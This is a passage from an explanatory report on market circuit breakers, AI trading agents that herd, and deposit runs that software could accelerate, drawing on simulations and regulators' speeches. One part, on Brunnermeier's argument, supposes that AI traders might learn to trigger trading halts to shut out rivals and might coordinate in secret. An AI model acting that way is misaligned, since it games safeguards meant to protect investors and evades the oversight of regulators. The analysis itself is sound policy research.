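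China's two triggers were close together, like those in the design the US had abandoned 18 years earlier. In October 1997, US trading resumed at 3:06 pm after the first halt, then hit the second trigger at 3:30, which closed the market. Many in the industry suspected that the narrow gap between the triggers had encouraged selling, because anyone who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day. The current US rule leaves six percentage points between its first two triggers and closes the market only after a 20% fall.

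That rule had its first real use in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It halted trading on four days, each time at the 7% level. The MWCB Working Group's figures for the S&P 500 show what followed:

| Day | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

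The halting mechanism worked, and trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped on time. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The index never reached the 13% trigger. The working group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm.

It is harder to tell whether the halts themselves calmed the market. On three of the four days, they came within six minutes of the opening, when prices tend to be volatile. The working group's members also had a stake in the system they were judging. So did the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body whose study found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed.

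*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* makes a more careful comparison, using detailed trading data to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. Just after trading reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading also increased, and investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. On balance, the study supports the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, was more doubtful, and asked in an MIT Sloan article whether such frequent pauses were necessary when the shock to the economy was real. A pause can bring back buyers who left because they were confused, but it can do little when investors correctly think that companies are worth less than they were the day before.

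### The magnet effect

A trading halt may come sooner if traders expect it, because they rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can occur without panic.

Their model has two kinds of investor, who disagree about how well shares will do. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. While the market is open, the optimists can manage this debt by selling as prices fall. During a halt they can't sell, so they are left with the debt and a falling investment. They must therefore reduce their borrowing by the time trading stops, and the price moves towards what the pessimists are willing to pay. Everyone expects this, so the price starts to drop before the halt. This raises both volatility and the chance of reaching the trigger.

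A simplified version shows how the effect feeds on itself. Let d be the extra fall in price that a halt would cause, in per cent, and let s be the amount by which each further 1% fall raises the chance of a halt. Bad news that would otherwise lower the price by 1% then lowers it by

1 / (1 − s·d)

Far from the trigger, s is close to zero, so the news has its ordinary effect. If d is 2 and each 1% fall adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a halt (s = 0.2), then s·d is 0.4 and the price drops by 1.67%.

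Even so, the breaker may benefit investors as a group. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they gain if the halt mainly prevents foolish speculation and lose if it prevents them from sharing risk.

The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined Chinese shares approaching their daily price ceilings while the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. This evidence is thin, however, because few shares hit their ceilings in a collapsing market.

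In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China's experience in favour of raising the first US trigger from 7% back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020, noting that the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unconnected with either trigger, and that on 11 March it fell 6.07% and then turned back. The reversal on 11 March counts against a strong magnet effect. The index's path after the halts is little evidence either way, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. On 16 March there was only one second of trading in which to look for it. The absence of a magnet effect in these four cases may also reflect the design of the rule, since a 15-minute halt gives traders much less to fear than China's early closure did.

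One remedy is to make the trigger harder to anticipate. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that the effect is weaker when a halt depends on how violently the price is moving rather than on a fixed level.

### Designs that remove the reward for speed

Circuit breakers take effect only when something goes wrong and leave the rules of ordinary trading unchanged. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that those rules were themselves flawed. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes what a share is worth, the market maker races to cancel its old offer while other firms race to trade against it. If the market maker is competing with nine equally fast firms, it loses the race nine times out of ten. It covers those losses by giving every customer a slightly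 worse price.

The three economists studied price gaps between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed, and the profits went to whichever firm was fastest that year.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news arriving in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, a thousandth of the time. Even then, firms chasing the same outdated offer would have to outbid one another, so they would compete on price instead of speed.

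A speed bump is a milder change. IEX, an exchange the SEC approved in 2016, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update the prices of certain customers' orders before faster traders can exploit the old prices. Other exchanges have sought bumps that slow only the traders who accept offers, while letting market makers cancel without delay. In 2020 the SEC rejected such a bump, of four milliseconds, at one of Cboe's exchanges, partly because it could not see why one group of traders should have the advantage.

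Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They found that races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and estimated that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Still, few large exchanges have adopted batch auctions for the main trading day, and Taiwan's exchange replaced its auctions, held every five seconds, with continuous trading in 2020.

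Neither design gives people much more time to think. With an auction every tenth of a second, the five-minute plunge of 2010 would have contained 3,000 auctions. Batch auctions might have softened the E-mini's 1% drop in the final half second, but they would not have produced buyers for the 75,000 contracts a fund was selling.

### Overnight trading since December 2026

Closing each evening was also a safeguard of a sort, since it gave people time to absorb news and check their systems. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity* that five US exchanges began overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The new session runs from 9 pm to 4 am, leaving a one-hour break each weekday, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made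 up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026. Prices are likely to jump more overnight because there are so few buyers and sellers.

The protections are looser at night than during the day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands 20% away from two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade before 7:45 pm. Suppose the $25 share closes at $25.00 and slips to $24.00 by 7:45. Its lower band is 20% below the lower price, or $19.20, and its upper band is 20% above the higher one, or $30.00. The bands stay fixed all night. If the share hits one, trading doesn't pause automatically, but the listing exchange may halt it until the session ends.

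At night, when fewer people are watching, exchanges rely on human judgement to decide whether to halt a share, a decision that software makes in 15 seconds during the day. Trading agents like Robinhood's can run while their owners sleep. The SEC's reasoning is still defensible, because private overnight venues already used 20% bands, a halted share can reopen the next day when there are more buyers, and the exchanges must propose permanent rules once they have data.

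Participants at a roundtable warned the SEC that a limit band can also hold a share at an unrealistic price when real news justifies a larger move (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). Something similar happened on three of the halt days in March 2020, when E-mini futures hit their 5% limit overnight, hours before share trading opened.

Between 4 am and 9:30 am neither set of bands applies. The exchanges left this gap so that prices could respond freely to company announcements, many of which come out early in the morning. The trading firm Optiver argued in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordinated halts for shares and futures should also cover the hours before the opening. For now, exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades at night, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*.

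### Conditions for a breaker to work

A circuit breaker needs to cover every place where the activity can continue. In March 2020 all US stock exchanges halted together under shared rules, but there were small gaps where those rules met the rules of other markets. CME had no automatic link to the halt. Its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades.

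The trigger must also be something that a computer can measure immediately and that everyone accepts. An index level usually qualifies, but it is less reliable when many of the shares in the index have not started trading, as on 16 March 2020. A fund's price is a poor guide to fair value when the shares it holds are not trading.

Someone must have clear authority to stop and restart trading. Each US share has one listing exchange that declares the pause and runs the reopening auction, so nobody has to negotiate during a crash. Knight's staff had the power to switch off their own router, but they had no pre-agreed limit for doing so without first diagnosing the fault.

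Finally, stopping has to be safe. The owner of a paused share still has it and usually loses only the chance to trade for a few minutes. Even this can hurt investors who have borrowed, which is why Chen's optimists sell early. Pausing a payment can do more harm, because a shop or an employer may need the money that minute. Proposals to put breakers on AI agents outside exchanges have to account for activities like this.

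## AI trading agents that react alike

A trading halt gives people time to think, but if they all decide to sell, the selling will continue when the market reopens. AI agents could make this more likely, since many run on the same few models and use the same news. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations, and the most detailed one suggests that similarities in the models' outputs matter less than the automatic risk limits attached to the models.

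### From written rules to learned ones

The algorithm that sold the mutual fund's E-minis in 2010 followed a rule that a person had written and anyone could check. Newer systems learn their behaviour instead. Some learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a common version, keeps an estimate of what each action earns in each situation and corrects it after every attempt:

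new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

Suppose the program estimates that selling after a price fall will earn $10, but the result is $20, including estimated later earnings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises its estimate to $11. After enough attempts, it may always sell after a fall, though nobody programmed it to.

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) learn from vast amounts of text, and their owners direct them in ordinary English. Unlike the 2010 algorithm, they can react to a speech or a court ruling, and changing their instructions can change how they trade.

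Trading rules learned from data can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) imagines a system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates to earn good returns. Long-term bonds gain when rates fall, so the system might learn to hold them, and it would keep holding them after rates began to rise. If rival firms trained their systems on the same decades, they would all make this mistake at once.

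Few firms yet let such systems trade freely. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Business Quarter reported that 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy and only 2% broad autonomy. The agents' actions need not be trades, so the share of firms whose agents buy and sell may well be smaller.

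### From the same news to the same sale

Agents that interpret news alike will tend to attempt the same trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (not the team that modelled the magnet effect) in which two leading language models rated the mood of financial text. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78. Language models also extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. After prices fell, agents that did this would predict a further fall.

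Their selling lowers prices, which can force other investors to sell regardless of what they think of the shares. For example, a fund might hold $400 of shares, bought with $100 of its own money and $300 of borrowed money. If prices fall 5%, the shares are worth $380 and the fund's own money shrinks to $80. To get back to $4 of shares for every $1 of its own money, the fund must sell $60 of shares, about 16% of its holdings.

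Meanwhile, buyers become scarce. A market maker who has just bought from one seller meets others who want to sell the same share, and its own software may have read the same news. Each sale then moves the price further and triggers more forced selling. Kohli describes this loop with a number κ, the part of any price fall that forced selling adds again. An initial fall of 1% grows to

1 / (1 − κ) per cent

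The total fall is 2% when κ is 0.5 and 5% when κ is 0.8. The value of κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of agents with automatic risk limits, and the effect of each sale on the price.

Traders that react alike can sell together even without machine speed. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance, a formula for selling as prices fell, and those sales took hours. In August 2007, investment funds with similar holdings sold them together over several days. Slower selling gives officials more time to respond, but a 15-minute trading halt does little to change what the traders want to sell. Very fast agents that disagree mostly trade with one another, so their orders largely cancel out.

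### A model of automated wealth management

In October 2026, Kohli, an independent researcher, published a simulation of a market in which AI agents manage money for ordinary investors. The market contains shares in 20 large US companies. Their underlying returns come from real daily returns for 1990 to 2022, cut into stretches averaging 20 days and reshuffled. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of the shares, proposes a portfolio, checks the portfolio's risk and trades.

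An agent updates its view only when the client consults it. Clients do this on 10% of days when prices have not moved, but on 40% of days after a market move twice the usual size. The risk check runs every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, so they hold fewer shares when prices swing more. If market volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, such an agent sells half its shares. Of all agents, 30% have a loss limit that halves the client's holding once the portfolio is 15% below its peak.

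Kohli based the similarity of the agents' views on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the world total. The calculation also accounts for overlap between providers' views and for some variety from each client's circumstances. On these figures, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many million clients the agents serve. If usage were spread evenly over very many providers, that number would rise only to 3.5.

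The main result is how far the agents push the market down in a very bad week, defined as the five-day fall they exceed only one time in a hundred. That fall is 0.62% when they manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. Even 1% would be hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares, more than a thousand times the amount in Robinhood's agent accounts.

Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. At a 5% market share, the estimated ratio is 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true difference could be slight. Ordinary volatility rises only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

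In the simulation, market falls are no worse when most agents use one provider's model. The agents mostly act on their views by moving money from one share to another, so a shared opinion produces crowded trades in particular companies but little net selling across the market. The market falls when the agents' risk limits make them move into cash together.

Concentration among providers does matter when an error affects only one of them. Kohli fed the agents a false pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the signal reached only the dominant provider, whose models served about 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equally sized providers. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by more than 1.2% regardless of how evenly the agents were divided among them.

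Kohli also added the agents to seven real periods of market stress. In 2020 the 20 shares fell 39.7% from peak to trough, and agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 the agents would have made the trough slightly shallower, by selling early and buying back before the end. The agents are therefore most dangerous in sudden crashes.

### Which remedies worked in the model

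Kohli reran the simulation with the same price histories and clients, changing one thing at a time. The agents managed 5% of the market in each case.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | none |
| Much more personalised advice | 6% larger |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
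| Trades spread over ten days | 36% smaller |
| Varied settings for risk limits | 52% smaller |
| Daily cap on agents' trading once it surges | 27–59% smaller |
| Five-day trading, varied settings and a medium cap | 63% smaller |

Varying the settings stops agents from all selling at the same level of volatility or loss. This helped more than slowing the agents down, which supports treating similarity as a separate problem from speed. Adding noise was the worst option. It made agents trade up to 11 times a portfolio's value each year, and at its strongest it cost clients about 2.3 percentage points a year in risk-adjusted returns.

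The best remedy depends on the type of limit. When all the agents had volatility targets, varying their settings cut the fall by 65%. Spreading trades over five days cut it by only 19%, because all the agents still saw the same rise in volatility. With loss limits, spreading trades cut the fall by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect because clients' different portfolios already staggered the sales.

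The tightest cap worked well on its own but restricted trading on more than half of all days. In the combined remedy, a medium cap applied on fewer than one day in a hundred. That combination reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients.

These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute sizes of the falls, since the standard case produced a fall of 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. The simulated agents are simple rules standing in for language models, and Kohli assumed, without measuring it, that half of them would have volatility targets. If few real agents have such targets, their selling will be smaller than in the model. Real agents might also tell clients to leave the market altogether after alarming news, in which case shared opinions would matter more than Kohli found. The model also leaves out professional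 traders, who might buy when agents sell too much, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse.

### Experiments with language-model traders

Research with actual language models has produced mixed results. Kohli cites a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which models trading a single asset behaved alike, and more so as they became more capable. Using many different models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's behavior. Kohli based the overlap between providers in the wealth-management model on this estimate, so that model is not independent evidence of the overlap.

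*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand and colleagues that Brunnermeier cites, found that Q-learning programs coordinated more closely than language models, whose behaviour was varied and hard to predict. That variety somewhat eases the concern about herding, but Central Banking summarised the bank's research as finding that both types of AI amplify distress in markets.

Language models may herd less than people. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), gave them classic laboratory tests in which each trader has private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than human participants had. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd when following others was profitable.

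These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because "herding" has more than one meaning. The laboratory tests measure copying, and each trader in them gets separate information. Agents in a real market may all have the same information, so an agent that ignores the others can still sell at the same moment as many of them because it reasons as they do.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan reports a quick test in which he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three clearly different verses. But verses can differ in far more ways than trades can, since an agent that judges a share risky can do little except sell, hold or buy it. Rajan also raised the possibility that AI might not panic when people do, and might supply liquidity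 when they will not.

Central banks have begun a larger experiment. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), in which language-model agents would act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS runs the project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. A project poster lists plans to compare these agents with rule-based ones, identify what makes them act alike, test them under stress and try ways of changing their behaviour. This could fill the main gap in Kohli's work, which uses rules in place of language models. The project was still under way in November and had not yet produced numbers that could settle the question.

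### Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding"

Even agents that disagree with one another could make markets less stable if people cannot understand what they do. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, made this argument to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026. Economists usually assume that traders may know different facts but describe the world in similar terms. Under what he calls "asymmetric understanding", one side can predict how the second will respond, but the second keeps misreading the first. AI models learn about people from enormous amounts of human writing, but people often cannot turn a model's inner workings into reasons they recognise.

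His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. They saw its value only after it had helped the program win.

A trader who buys during a fall is betting that the price has dropped too far, and she has little basis for that bet if she cannot tell why it dropped. Even if she is right, the price may fall further before it recovers, and she could have to sell at a loss if she cannot wait. So human traders hold back, liquidity shrinks and each sale moves the price more. Firms' systems withdrew for a similar reason in the flash crash, which suggests that the mechanism is real and can occur without AI.

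Brunnermeier's central remedy is to divide markets. People would trade on a slow, simple venue and AI agents on a fast one, so that if AI trading broke down, human trading could continue. The human venue would also keep people in practice at trading. He accepts that markets would be less efficient in normal times and compares the arrangement to watertight compartments in a ship.

Slow and fast venues are hard to keep separate. Arbitrage can spread a price fall from one venue to another, as it did in 2010, and traders can leave a slow venue for a faster one. If both venues traded the same shares, regulators would have to restrict arbitrage between them, and the human venue would need enough buyers to be useful in a crisis.

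He thinks the usual emergency controls are less dependable than they look. Circuit breakers have worked so far, but AI traders might learn to trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions before the reopening auction. A kill switch for all AI trading could leave hedges half finished and remove the market makers that supply most of the liquidity. The threat to use it would be credible only if the human venue could take over the essential trading.

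Requiring a person to approve large trades can be an unreliable safeguard. If approval is rarely needed, the agent acts alone when it matters most, but if people are asked constantly, they approve trades without looking. A reviewer who can't understand a trade is guessing, however often approval is needed. Checks by other AI systems help only if those systems differ from one another, since a hundred near-identical checkers are little better than one.

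Brunnermeier also proposes that regulators have a more advanced model than the firms they supervise, and that stress tests include the failure or sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. He would require trading systems to have varied designs, mainly to make secret coordination harder. Kohli's results are compatible with this, but suggest that varying risk limits would do more to prevent market-wide selling than varying model providers. Brunnermeier presents the whole scheme as speculative preparation for an extreme case and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

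Rajan doubted that the problem is so new, since people's decisions are also hard to explain. He thought the real contest may be between people using AI on both sides. Regulators already require banks to hold capital and lenders demand collateral, and these protections work even when nobody knows why a trader made a bad trade. He saw correlated behaviour as perhaps the greatest danger, citing portfolio insurance in 1987, but wanted more experience and debate before changing policy.

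### Whether present rules are enough

The Bank of England has publicly become more worried about AI trading agents as they have improved. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned of semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" that traders might not fully understand, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's (2026) *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

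The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, said that firms' own risk management and the existing supervision of individual firms could help contain the risks of AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, including the use of agents. This argument for relying on present rules is reasonable for a single firm whose model makes bad loans, but less convincing for trading agents that react alike, because every firm can stay within its limits while all of them sell together.

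Breeden similarly said in her June speech that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what AI models do, in addition to whether each firm uses them well. She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and she thought it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action. She did not announce new rules, but said the Bank's simulations could help show whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models, and whether agents' goals could include the public interest.

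Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge in April and pointed to its tests of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the committee's view in November, said more about the technology than about trading rules. According to the report, recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, and shared technology and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter reported that the committee still thought agents had only limited use in the most important financial functions. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, and noted that harm could arise even if every agent worked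 as intended.

To apply that policy, regulators would need to know when agents are starting to act alike. Kohli tested several possible warning signs in 240 simulated economies, using the first half of each to predict the worst falls in the second. The concentration of model providers had no predictive value. A measure that combined swings in the agents' total trading with market volatility and the price effect of their trades explained 56% of the variation. Trading platforms could supply the totals without revealing any client's trades. However, there is not yet enough real data on agents' trading to check whether the measure works outside the model.

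## Bank runs when software moves the deposits

Investors who rush to sell a share push its price down, so each seller gets a little less than the one before. A bank, by contrast, owes depositors the full amount on demand, so those who withdraw early get all their money, while latecomers may have to wait or take a loss. Depositors therefore have good reason to withdraw early whenever others seem likely to withdraw.

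Suppose a bank has $100 in deposits, $20 in cash and bonds it can sell at once, and $88 in good loans that borrowers will repay over several years. The bank is sound because its assets exceed its debts by $8. But a buyer who must decide today will pay only 70 cents for each dollar of loans. The bank can pay the first $20 of withdrawals from its liquid assets without a loss. After that, it gives up a dollar of loans for every 70 cents it pays out, and once withdrawals pass about $39, its remaining loans are worth less than its remaining deposits. If everyone withdraws, the last $18 or so goes unpaid. A depositor who knows the loans are good should still withdraw if she expects total withdrawals to pass $39. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic model of this kind of run in 1983.

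Pure panics seem to be less common than the model might suggest. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner studied more than 5,000 American bank failures and found that most of the banks were insolvent anyway. Even then, the speed of the run matters, because it determines how long officials have to limit the damage. The example bank's liquid assets run out as follows:

| Withdrawals per day | Time until the liquid assets are gone |
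|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days |
| 10 | 2 days |
| 25 | about 19 hours |
| 60 | 8 hours |

### How the safeguards buy time

Most customers have no reason to run because their deposits are insured. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and it insures some types of account, such as joint accounts, separately. Companies often keep far more than $250,000 in one account.

Liquidity rules make banks hold enough cash and safe bonds to survive a bad month. The main one, the liquidity coverage ratio, applies in full only to the largest US banks:

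liquid assets / net outflows expected in a 30-day stress ≥ 100%

Regulators set expected outflows by type of deposit, typically 3% for stable, insured household deposits and 40% for uninsured company deposits not tied to services such as payroll. If the example bank has 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second, its expected outflow is 17.8, so its 20 is enough to pass. The international committee that wrote the rule chose 30 days because it thought managers and supervisors could act within that time. But 17.8 over 30 days is about 0.6 a day, slower than the outflow in any row of the table.

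A central bank can lend to a bank against its good loans, so the bank doesn't have to sell them for 70 cents on the dollar. In the US, this facility is called the discount window. To borrow quickly, a bank must already have signed the agreements and pledged the loans, and the Federal Reserve must have valued them.

If all this fails, the FDIC's weekend process stops withdrawals by closing the bank.

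### Silicon Valley Bank, 8–10 March 2023

About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Many belonged to technology startups that had raised money from the same small group of venture capital funds. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Fund managers told the startups to move their money.

On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion (Datos Insights, *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure*). That was a quarter of the bank's deposits, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026), and averages $29 million a minute even if spread over 24 hours. Customers had queued about $100 billion more for Friday, which would have brought the two-day total to roughly 85% of deposits. For the example bank, the equivalent withdrawals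 are 25 on the first day and 60 on the second.

The run was fast largely because customers heard the news within minutes and could order a transfer from a phone. Datos Insights attributes the speed partly to instant payment systems, which is doubtful, because the Federal Reserve's instant payment service did not open until July 2023 and companies usually send large sums by wire, a much older technology. No AI agents were involved, and the startups behaved alike without shared software because they took advice from the same few people.

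The bank and its regulators ran out of time. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had pledged little collateral at the discount window, had not tested its access in 2022 and could not move securities there quickly enough on the day of the run. By Thursday evening the bank's account was overdrawn by about $958 million. The FDIC usually has weeks to look for a buyer before a bank closes, but this time it had hours. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning rather than waiting for the end of business, as they usually do.

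The weekend stopped the withdrawals, as intended, but no buyer emerged. On Sunday the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including uninsured ones, and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending programme for other banks. First Citizens agreed to buy most of the business two weeks later. In June 2026 Hill, by then confirmed as the FDIC's chair, proposed that large banks' plans for their own failure rely less on long written narratives. Instead, he wanted officials to have rapid access to a failing bank's operating data, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*.

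Silicon Valley Bank was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, so its collapse did not test that rule. A rough calculation suggests the rule would have delayed the collapse only briefly. For every $100 in deposits, $94 of it uninsured, the rule would require a bank to hold about $38 in liquid assets. After losing $25 on the first day, the bank would have $13 left, which would last about five hours at the second day's rate. In January 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, suggested that larger banks should also prepare for a five-day stress. That is closer to the length of the actual run, though still longer.

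The bank's managers caused its troubles by putting money that customers could withdraw at any time into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Those losses had nearly wiped out its capital on paper, so the bank was already unsound before the panic. The mismatch in speed was in the safeguards around the bank, which could work only if a run took days or weeks.

### Deposits that stay put

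Banks also depend on an unwritten safeguard, which is that most customers don't bother to move their money. Customers of three banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn nothing, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). The average US checking account pays 0.1%, or $10 a year on $10,000, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5.0%, or $330 to $500.

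Many people forgo the extra interest because moving their money means comparing rates, opening an account, proving their identity and redirecting their bills. This takes about the same effort whether someone moves $1,000 or $100,000, so people with small balances have the least reason to bother. An AI agent could do nearly all of this work. Its owner might, for example, tell it once to keep $2,000 for bills and put the rest wherever it earns the most, and never think about it again.

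For banks, the first result would be a lasting loss of cheap funding. Paying 3.3% on a tenth of that $1.6 trillion would cost the three banks about $5.3 billion a year. Savers would gain what the banks lost, and most of the money would stay in the banking system. When a customer leaves for a better rate, the others have no new reason to hurry, and the bank can keep them by paying more. In a run, each withdrawal makes the next more urgent, and suddenly offering a high rate may only make the bank look desperate.

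A slow loss of cheap deposits can still lead to a run. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl argue that banks can safely hold long-term, fixed-rate loans because their deposits stay cheap when market rates rise. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans earning 3% and pays 0.1% on $100 of deposits. It makes $2.90 a year before other costs. If market rates are 4% and agents make the bank pay that rate on three-quarters of its deposits, the whole margin disappears. This may take years, but it leaves the bank weak and gives uninsured depositors a good reason to run.

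Agents looking for higher rates could also drain a bank quickly if many of them moved at once, even if no depositor was afraid. For instance, the company behind a popular assistant might change which savings account it recommends, and all its users' agents might move their deposits overnight. The example bank would still run out of liquid assets, though it could truthfully tell the central bank that its loans were good.

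### Muse, Slok and Barr

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can buy things for users through a digital wallet. It overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the US, and shares in JPMorgan and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Investors worried that the assistant would help people find cheaper providers.

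*Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a short note by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, then argued that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash automatically from checking accounts into better-paying ones. The note mainly describes banks losing cheap funding rather than a bank run. Apollo competes with banks for savings and borrowers, so it stands to gain if people come to see bank deposits as unstable.

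American Banker, a trade newspaper, published two replies within days. Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) said that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move everyone's deposits any time soon. Vigna's *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* (2026) said that Slok might be premature but was "not that premature".

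The technical hurdles are real, since paying a shop from a wallet is much simpler than opening an account at a new bank. Inertia is weaker evidence against Slok, because he argues that agents could remove it, but it still matters because customers have to set up the agent and trust it with their savings. *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, by the consultancy Curinos, divides the change into three phases. AI first helps people do familiar tasks faster, such as comparing rates. It then does things they could not realistically do themselves, such as watching the market all day, and finally it moves the money. Curinos thinks banking is still early in this process. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, but these are unusually keen users, and managing money can mean just asking for advice.

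Barr, who is still a Federal Reserve governor but no longer holds the supervision post, gave the most prominent warning on 16 November at a Milan conference on AI in finance. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) said that agents could notice differences in interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move money at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes", a passage quoted by Charles (2026) in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*. Such a run could be over before the bank could raise cash or regulators could intervene.

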